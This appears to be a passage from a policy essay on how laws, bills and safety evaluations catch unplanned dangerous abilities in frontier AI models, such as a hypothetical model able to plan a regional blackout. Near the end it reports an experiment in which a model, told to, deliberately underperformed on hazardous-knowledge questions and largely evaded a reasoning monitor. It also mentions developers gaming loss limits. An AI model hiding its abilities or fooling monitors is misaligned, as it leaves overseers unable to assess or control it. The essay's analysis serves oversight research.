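Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit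 should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a trigger for reviewing unplanned advances. Neither measure depends on the developer's aims, but perplexity also reflects better methods and data. If a company learned to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, the model could fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity would be the same. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of the AI evaluation group METR, who similarly called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

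Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. His best evidence came from OpenAI's published figures. Faisal gives these scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

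| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

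Using perplexity alone to trigger reviews has a serious weakness, especially for unplanned abilities, because it misses what a model learns after pretraining. If reinforcement learning on programming also makes a model better at attacking software, its pretraining loss will not change.

Ivanov's results for open models suggest that a limit on perplexity could still slow progress, by about half at most, if the leading companies' models behave the same way. That would delay both planned and unplanned abilities and give testers more time to look for them, but it wouldn't help testers work out where to look.

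Gaming is a problem because developers would want their models to seem worse at predicting text than they are. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, yet it could be as capable as any other model. Developers would need less obvious tricks, and an auditor with access to the model might find them.

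Companies could not yet share a single limit on loss, even if they were all honest. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. The companies would first have to agree on a common set of text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

### Using results as triggers for AI

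Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after reinforcement learning, a direct test of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures on models that the public can't use. Like the German decree, the three measures would trigger a review based on results, but developers would have to look for those results.

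If a company has to report a dangerous ability only when it happens to find one, it has a reason not to look very hard. A compute threshold can help by determining which companies must run tests, and any further steps then depend on the results. The threshold can be fairly crude, since crossing it only means more testing.

The table applies each trigger to three of the cases. For Mythos Preview, it assumes that Anthropic's account of its aims is accurate.

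| Trigger | Tabun | The mousepox virus | Mythos Preview's attacks on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | Missed, because the aim was insecticides | Missed, because the aim was pest control | Missed, because the aim was better coding and reasoning |
| Listed item | Missed, because the compound was new | Missed by the 2012 US list of agents | Caught if the list includes hacking |
| Resource used | Missed, because the amounts were small | Missed, because it took an ordinary laboratory | Unknown, because Anthropic has not published the model's training total |
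| Result found | Caught, because the decree required a report | Caught only if the team recognises and reports it | Caught, because Anthropic tested for it |

Anthropic had tests of whether a model could attack software only because people had worried about AI and hacking for years. A broad capability score might have shown that Mythos Preview was unusually strong without revealing that it could take over a browser.

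## What current and proposed AI laws check before release

The main laws and bills on frontier AI apply regardless of what a developer says it is trying to build. Those in force mostly cover models based on how much computing was used to train them, and require developers to look for certain dangers. Legislators named most of those dangers in advance, so a developer can comply fully and still miss a dangerous ability that the law doesn't name.

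A developer's stated purpose for an AI system affects what the law requires only in limited cases. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats some AI systems as high-risk because of their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, and exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't use that exemption. California requires developers to publish a model's intended uses, but those uses don't change what the developers must check.

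The companies' own safety policies also name dangers in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. In the original 2024 edition, METR found that every policy it studied set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Legislators have good reason to write lists, since a developer that faces heavy fines needs to know what it must do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another proposed federal framework because several of its duties depended on the undefined term "severe risk". It also pointed out that experts have no agreed way to measure even familiar dangers, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

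### An invented coding model

To compare the laws, suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model to write software. It earns $8 billion a year and has spent $20 billion on AI over three years. These figures put it above the thresholds in every law and bill that sets numerical ones.

The model became very good at simulating complicated systems as it learned to program. It can work out how to black out a whole region by switching large electrical loads on and off at the right moments. An attacker could do this with equipment they own or rent, without breaking into any computer. A long blackout in winter could kill more than 50 people. The company did not intend the model to have this ability, and nobody has tested for it.

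An unplanned ability may go unnoticed before release, or an engineer may find it by chance a week before launch and the company may want to go ahead anyway. What a law requires people to look for matters most when nobody has noticed the ability. Once the engineer knows about it, the question is who can stop the release.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the coding model used 20 times that. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk because of what it can do, for example after a warning from its panel of independent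 scientists.

Developers must evaluate these models and assess and reduce any systemic risks. The Act defines such risks to include foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A regional blackout would count, and the Act's preamble mentions disruption of critical sectors.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also follow a process to identify other systemic risks, using what they know about the model and similar ones.

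This duty to identify other risks is the part of current law best suited to an unplanned advance, but it depends on the developer thinking of those risks. A company that sees itself as making a programming tool may never consider risks to electricity grids. If it followed the process honestly and missed them, the Commission would struggle to argue that it had broken the Code. The Code also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but that testing is meant to improve understanding of a systemic risk, so most of it will probably stay close to risks the developer has already identified.

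If the engineer finds the ability, the company has to assess it. A developer that has signed the Code may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. It does not need EU approval to release the model. The Commission can later require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

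A recall works well for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, but it does little once people have downloaded the model or used it to plan an attack.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these measures requires developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

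California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", but the law lets them set the safety standard themselves. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it.

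SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and how it comes about. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
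- the model evades the control of its developer or user

Whether the law covers the ability depends on whether a person or the model carries out the plan. The blackout could easily be large enough. But if a person asks the model for a plan and then carries it out, the person is not using any of the listed weapons, and the model is neither acting alone nor escaping control. If the same model ran as an unsupervised agent and switched the loads itself, its conduct might amount to murder and would fall under the definition.

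California's and New York's laws also don't cover harm that builds up slowly. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both require the deaths or damage to come from a "single incident", so a hundred small blackouts that each killed one person would not count.

Under SB 53, the company does not have to look for the blackout ability. Even if the engineer finds it, the company can release the model without mentioning it in the required report. The state can seek fines from a developer that publishes no framework, breaks its own framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 does not let the state block a release.

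New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law. The ban would probably not have covered the blackout plan either, because its definition of critical harm also relied on a list of weapons and of crimes committed by a model acting on its own.

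Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. The July 2026 *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as "closely related" statutes on frontier safety. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares several state bills with the EU's AI Act, found that governments disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover.

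Whether a law applies also depends on how much computation was used to train the model. If the company had trained the coding model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU's law would have applied to it but California's would not. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations suggests that such cases could be common.

### The federal government's agreement with developers

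No US statute requires a federal check on a frontier model before release. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models by federal agencies, as ArcaMax reported. The order, number 14409, also created a classified government assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

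On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the government's task force agreed on the first ones. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing the deadline.

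The companies also promised that by the end of January they would set standards for their internal controls and create independent committees to review how well they are keeping the agreement. But IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the news site Semafor, says the parties have not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls will monitor. If the final definition is another list of weapons and cyberattacks, the auditors will have no particular reason to ask about electricity. A broader definition could give them a reason, but auditors who have agreed to check certain controls may not test for much else.

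In practice the government may have more influence than these documents suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would formalise what the administration already does. Companies that want government contracts, or fear stricter rules, may well treat a voluntary review as compulsory. An official who learned of the blackout ability could then probably delay the launch by asking. But the accord doesn't require the company to tell that official, and a future administration might not ask.

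### FRONTIER and its licensed verifiers

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills because it would set no binding safety standards.

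The July text is published in full as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, including its intended use |
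| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework is good enough |

The verifiers would be private organisations licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. That is much more than an outsider gets today, and it would help if the engineer in the case had written down what the model can do.

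The verifier would help less if nobody had noticed the new capability. It must judge whether the developer is controlling catastrophic risk, which the July text defines almost as California does, with cyber weapons added. That definition still doesn't cover helping a person plan a blackout. The verifier must also report at least every six months, but the text doesn't tie those reports to particular releases, so the company could launch the coding model between two of them.

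The same definition also shapes verifiers' incentives. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless the verifier warned the developer and the developer did nothing. Verifiers therefore have a strong reason to search hard for anything on the list, but a verifier would not lose its licence for missing the blackout ability, which is not on it.

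The Secretary of Commerce could stop a release by issuing an emergency order, which could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

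These powers apply only to an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a catastrophic risk, as already defined, that is present or impending. If the engineer reported the blackout ability to the verifier, and the verifier passed the report to the Secretary, the Secretary would have to argue that the ability somehow fitted the list. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint that the July bill would let the government "see a lot, but still only act on large events".

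The July text also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. In setting the threshold, the Under Secretary is supposed to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. As these improve, the threshold would need to fall to keep covering the same abilities, and Congress would have to pass another law to allow that.

Anthropic has been promoting a draft bill with a similar list. *Politico* obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises *Politico*'s account. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.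 The blackout plan is not among these "enumerated" risks, as the draft calls them.

### MONITOR and approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations for testing. In September, Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

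Requiring approval changes what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the engineer has shown that the model's plans work in a simulator, but nobody knows whether they would work on a real grid. Under FRONTIER, the company could launch unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk and was prepared to defend that finding. MONITOR would prohibit the launch until the regulator was satisfied, so this uncertainty would count against release.

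This helps only if the regulator hears about the question. If nobody has thought about electricity grids, the company will submit good results on weapons and hacking, and the regulator may well approve the model.

### The SAFE AI Act and limits on growth

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

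Her remark comes from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The sponsors released draft text on 2 December but have not yet introduced the bill.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft is the strongest of the three bills. The government would place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, internal or public. Testing before internal use matters because Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

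That wording could cover the blackout ability more easily than a list of weapons could. Evaluators who work inside the company would also be more likely to hear what the engineer had found. But they would still have to decide what to test, and standards written in advance will mostly cover dangers somebody has already thought of.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require developers to keep within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Both kinds of limit would apply regardless of the developer's aims. Whether a limit on capability growth would catch an unplanned advance depends on how officials measure that growth.

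If regulators scored models out of 100 in 20 fields and let the average rise by no more than 5 points per release, a coding model could gain 40 points in electrical engineering and still pass. If it gained 3 points in each of the other 19 fields, its average would rise by only 4.85 points. A separate limit for each field would catch the jump only if electrical engineering were one of the fields tested. A limit on inputs, such as computing power, would slow gains in every ability and give people more time to notice unexpected ones.

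The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which could encourage them to look beyond any official list. The rule seems to fit a model that causes a blackout by itself better than one that advises a person who causes one.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Mythos Preview came about six months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, so developers could release several generations of models before the evaluators started work.

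None of the three bills has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

| Law or proposal | What brings the coding model in | What somebody must look for | Who could stop its release over the blackout ability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | The developer, though the Commission can restrict or recall the model later | In force, with fines possible since August |
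| State laws, with California's as the example | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for bigger companies | Listed catastrophic risks | Only the developer | California's in force, New York's from 1 January 2027, Illinois's enacted |
| Federal accord | The developer signed it | "Critical areas", not yet fully defined | Formally, only the developer | Nonbinding, with auditors due by 31 December |
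| FRONTIER, July text | More than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Listed catastrophic risks | Only the developer, unless the Secretary can fit the ability into the list | Pending in the House, and since revised |
| MONITOR | It is an advanced model | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | The regulator, by withholding approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | It is a frontier model | Whatever the government's standards and evaluators cover | The Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft |

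### The case for licensing

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models can develop unexpected abilities, that misuse is hard to prevent once people have a model, and that a model's abilities can spread through theft, copying or open release. The best-known argument for licensing frontier models rests on these claims. If all three are true, the safest time to act is before release. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences as one way to enforce safety standards, but warned that a badly designed scheme could slow useful innovation or favour the companies already in the lead.

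One objection to licensing is that a licence doesn't help anyone find an ability they haven't thought of. If nobody notices the blackout ability, the model gets its licence. On this view, unexpected abilities are a reason for wider testing and a power to block dangerous models, and the SAFE draft would provide both without a general licence.

But licensing has an advantage when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be for unplanned abilities. Researchers have had years to develop tests for hacking and biology, and can compare a new model's scores with older ones. In a field where nobody expected an advance, the only evidence may be worrying results that one engineer got in an afternoon with a simulator. An official who must prove imminent danger will struggle with so little evidence, but one deciding on a licence can ask for more tests. I think this is the strongest reason to prefer licensing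 to emergency orders.

Licensing delays every model, including the harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it holds up each release by three months, that one model in 50 has a dangerous ability nobody planned, and that reviewers catch half of these models. Over a hundred releases, licensing would then cause 300 months of delay in total and stop one dangerous model. The delay could be well worth it if that model would have caused a disaster, but not if the company would have fixed the problem anyway. The share of dangerous models is especially hard to estimate because nobody knows how often unplanned abilities appear.

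### Carpenter's doubts and the text of the bills

Carpenter doubted that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI, partly because it is hard to say what the regulator has approved when a model keeps changing. The FRONTIER text tries to address this by requiring a new report after a "substantial modification", such as releasing the model's weights or adding a feature. This requirement covers many of the changes he had in mind.

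The definition is partly circular. A change counts as substantial only if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, but the developer may not know whether it does until somebody has assessed the change. The Under Secretary would have to write clearer criteria within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The definition also does not cover a model that stays the same while people find a better way to use it. If a customer discovered the blackout ability with an ordinary prompt a month after release, the definition would not apply, because the company would not have modified the model.

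Carpenter also doubted that anyone could assign sensible probabilities to harms that nobody has imagined. Under the July text, the verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of each. For the coding model, the benefits are fairly easy to estimate, because the company knows what programmers will pay for it. The assessment would look careful, but the most important risk, the blackout, would count as zero, both because it is outside the definition and because nobody knows about it.

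Drug regulators also approve products without knowing every side effect, and their reviews still catch a great deal. A drug trial can reveal a harm that nobody predicted, because doctors watch the whole patient and volunteers mention unrelated symptoms, such as a headache in an angina trial. Testers get no such unprompted report when an AI model is able to black out a region. Approval of AI models would work more like drug approval if developers had to let a varied group of people use each model freely for a while and report anything odd.

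### Whether approval would suppress useful accidents

Approval could also prevent useful surprises, because scientists would have less freedom to follow an unexpected result if a regulator approved their research according to a stated plan. Congressman Fountain's demand that NIH approve every change of direction had this problem.

The objection is strong against requiring approval of a developer's plans, but none of the three federal bills appears to do that. They address how dangerous a model is, whatever its developer set out to make. Under these bills, OpenAI could have noticed that GPT-3 wrote simple programs and then trained Codex without asking anyone to approve the change of aim.

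Licence conditions could still depend on the developer's stated plans. A cautious regulator might approve a model only for the uses its developer had tested, much as the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions. A regulator that had approved GPT-3 only for writing prose would have slowed its use for programming. The regulator could instead list forbidden uses and allow everything else. That would allow harmless uses nobody had expected, but also the blackout plan, since nobody would have thought to forbid it.

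Delay is a more serious drawback. Outsiders often find what a model can do after its release, as Kojima and colleagues did, and most of them can't use a model while it waits for approval. A limit on the growth of capabilities would have a similar effect, because it would hold back unexpected abilities that are useful, such as designing medicines, along with dangerous ones, such as causing blackouts.

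Regulators can reduce this drawback by letting some outsiders use a model before release. Under the July text of FRONTIER, sharing a model with outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as releasing it. A developer that shares a model confidentially for security reasons can also delay publishing its report, as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary first or at the same time. An arrangement like Anthropic's with its Mythos Preview partners could probably qualify for the second exception. But those partners used the model to look for security flaws, and the coding model would need at least one tester who knew about power grids.

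## What evaluations find when nobody knows what to look for

An evaluation starts when somebody chooses a danger to test for. Testers write tasks that stand in for it, run the model on them, and compare its score with a threshold. The hypothetical coding model, which can plan a regional blackout without breaking into any computer, could complete all of today's routine tests for dangerous abilities without revealing that one.

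### From a danger to a score

Developers decide which dangers to test for by imagining how a model could cause severe harm. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind took its weapons scenarios from published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement. These sources are sensible, but each depends on somebody having already thought of the danger. Google DeepMind also called its estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little past data.

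Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company uses such scenarios. For each of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, Google identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need, and calls this a critical capability level. If a model reaches neither these levels nor the lower ones Google also tracks, the company considers its risk acceptable. The blackout plan is not on any of the listed paths, so this process would exclude the ability before anyone wrote a test for it.

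Tests of listed dangers also become less informative once every new model passes them, because they can't separate a model that barely passes from one that could do something much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes retiring two hacking tests for this reason. On one of the tests now in use, Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

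Anthropic had the same problem that month with Claude Mythos 5.1. The company skipped its automated tests of AI research because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. A version of the model without safeguards also scored in the worrying range on a test of its ability to run influence campaigns. Anthropic called that result inconclusive, partly because the test seemed too easy and the people being influenced were simulated.

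Even a hard test of the right danger can miss an ability if the model lacks the tools to show it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On CyberSecEval 2, a security test from Meta, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write input past the memory set aside for it. Google's Project Naptime, the forerunner of Big Sleep, gave the same model better tools. With them, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

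Models also give up early or refuse to answer. Anthropic added a version of one hacking test that automatically prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped too soon. Refusals are harder to deal with. On a test of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, OpenAI found that Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, well below the 80% that marks expert level. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. Astra's real ability is presumably somewhere in between, so these figures don't show whether it reaches expert level.

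A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on 400 questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When Astra was told to avoid detection as well, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows only that it can hide an ability. But OpenAI concluded that the company probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed.

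Finally, a score leaves out most of what happened in the test. While attacking recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra discovered two previously unknown ones and used them in its attacks. OpenAI noticed and started reporting them to the software's maintainers. The success rate alone would not have shown that the model had found anything new.

### The fields that developers test

The three developers' published documents for 2026 name much the same severe dangers:

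| Developer | Severe dangers it assesses |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated research, misaligned models in high-stakes work |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |

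Developers test much more than this. Anthropic also reports on child safety, self-harm, political bias, elections, honesty, and whether hidden instructions on a web page can hijack the model. Its tests of useful skills cover programming, mathematics, law, office work, health care, biology and reading charts. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's November system card, suggests that the main safety headings had hardly changed by then.

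None of the headings in the September card is about power grids. Anthropic names energy, robotics and weapons development as fields in which automated research could threaten international security, but the evidence it gives is mostly about AI research. Even a test of energy research might not include planning a blackout.

A list of fields to test can still catch an ability the developer wasn't aiming for, as long as the ability falls in one of those fields. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5's hacking ability even though it says it did not specifically train the model for hacking and attributes any such skill to general improvement.

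### Why a failed test sets no upper limit

A model that breaks into a practice system has shown that it can, but one that fails may have failed for many reasons besides lack of ability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one, because testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have drawn out its full ability. OpenAI also calls its results "a lower bound" and says that other prompts, more training, longer runs or different tools could reveal more ability.

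Barnett and Thiergart make an exception, in principle, for misuse by people. Testers then need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could do. They might manage this with advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. But the advantage mostly disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it, and governments may put more effort into an attack than any testing team can match.

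The exception doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no person has managed to bring out. Fine-tuning only partly solves this problem. Testers can train a model on known security flaws to see how good it could become at exploiting them, but they have no examples to train it on for a kind of attack that nobody has invented.

This argument has limits. If skilled people spend months trying to get a model to do something and fail, we can reasonably be more confident that it can't. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that letting testers fine-tune a model gives a more reliable upper estimate of its abilities. But that estimate applies only to abilities that somebody tried to bring out. Nobody has tried to bring out an ability that nobody has thought of, so there is no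 evidence yet that the model lacks it.

A low score on one test can be a poor guide to how well models do on related tasks. In one of the biology tests in Astra's system card, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. It scored 0%, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 models could design proteins that bind. The two reports don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different and the laboratory results came from designs by a later version.

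### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never does the thing they are worried about. If it did that thing in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no cases in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the testers can rule out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence.

The highest rate still compatible with *n* clean trials is about 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The shortcut gives too high a rate for very small samples, so the table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ, and rounds the results.

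| Trials with no occurrence | Highest rate still plausible | Occurrences this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 3,100,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

A 1% rate means about 100,000 occurrences in ten million uses. An attacker who can try 300 times, with a 1% chance each time, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Expensive tests often use small samples. Anthropic, for example, gave each model eight attempts at a biological design task. Eight failures would have been consistent with a success rate of almost one in three.

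The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 30 tasks and run each one ten times, they have 300 results, but a model that fails a task once may well fail it every time. In the worst case, they have only 30 independent trials, and the highest plausible rate rises to about 10%.

Above all, the limit applies only to what the trials could reveal. Three hundred clean hacking tests put no limit on how often the model would help to plan a blackout. More trials of the same kind don't remove this restriction. Running GPT-4 Turbo thousands more times with its original tools would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but would not have shown that better tools could raise the figure to 71%.

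### Experts and early users

Evaluators can look for unlisted abilities by letting people explore. In its biology and chemistry work, Anthropic had experts develop scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate how much it helped them. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it zero out of four, the score for a model that adds nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. With only three chemists, it is hard to tell whether the gap reflects the scenarios they chose, how they prompted the model, or how strictly they scored it.

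In a more elaborate exercise, five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. The best team without a plant-disease specialist scored higher on every measure than one of the teams with a specialist. This is useful evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise, but the exercise took a lot of skilled people's time and covered one task in a field that was already on the list.

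Ordinary work with a new model covers a wider range of tasks than routine tests do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing before release the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics. Few developers would think to include either in routine tests. But companies fill launch announcements with successes that customers will like, and early users are more likely to try things that help with their own work than to ask how to cause a regional blackout.

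Finding an unexpected capability depends heavily on luck. Suppose one professional in 500 would think to ask the coding model about switching electrical loads. A random panel of 100 professionals would have only an 18% chance of including one. By the rule of three, the company would need about 1,500 people for a 95% chance. It could do much better by inviting people from different fields, such as an electrical engineer, a water engineer and someone who runs a port, instead of another hundred programmers.

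### Watching for a break in the trend

Developers can also run a model on many tests and check whether it has improved faster than expected. This takes little extra work, since they run most of the tests anyway. Mythos 5.1 scored 162 on Anthropic's general capabilities index, with a 95% range of 158 to 169. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 5, had scored about 161. Anthropic now thinks the jump with Mythos Preview was a one-time rise in the trend that did not speed up later progress.

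The range for Mythos 5.1 is much wider than the gap between it and Opus 5, so a big gain in one narrow skill could easily disappear in the noise. Kearns also points out that when researchers use statistical methods from psychology to extract a general ability from many test scores, the result tends mostly to reflect model size. He built a method that separates size from particular abilities, and it better predicted scores on tests it had not been fitted to.

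The most useful results for finding unplanned abilities may be scores in one field that are far higher than the model's general score would predict. They give testers a reason to look harder at that field and related fields. Testers could search for such scores in results they already have. For example, Anthropic gave METR the scores of Mythos 5.1 on 212 benchmarks. But this method can't find a skill that none of the tests covers.

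### Long tasks in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluations" for tests in which researchers give an AI agent one long, realistic task, step in when something irrelevant to the test blocks it, and then read the record of what it did. In one of their tests, an agent published an iPhone app and needed help with only one problem it had caused, which was losing track of some login details.

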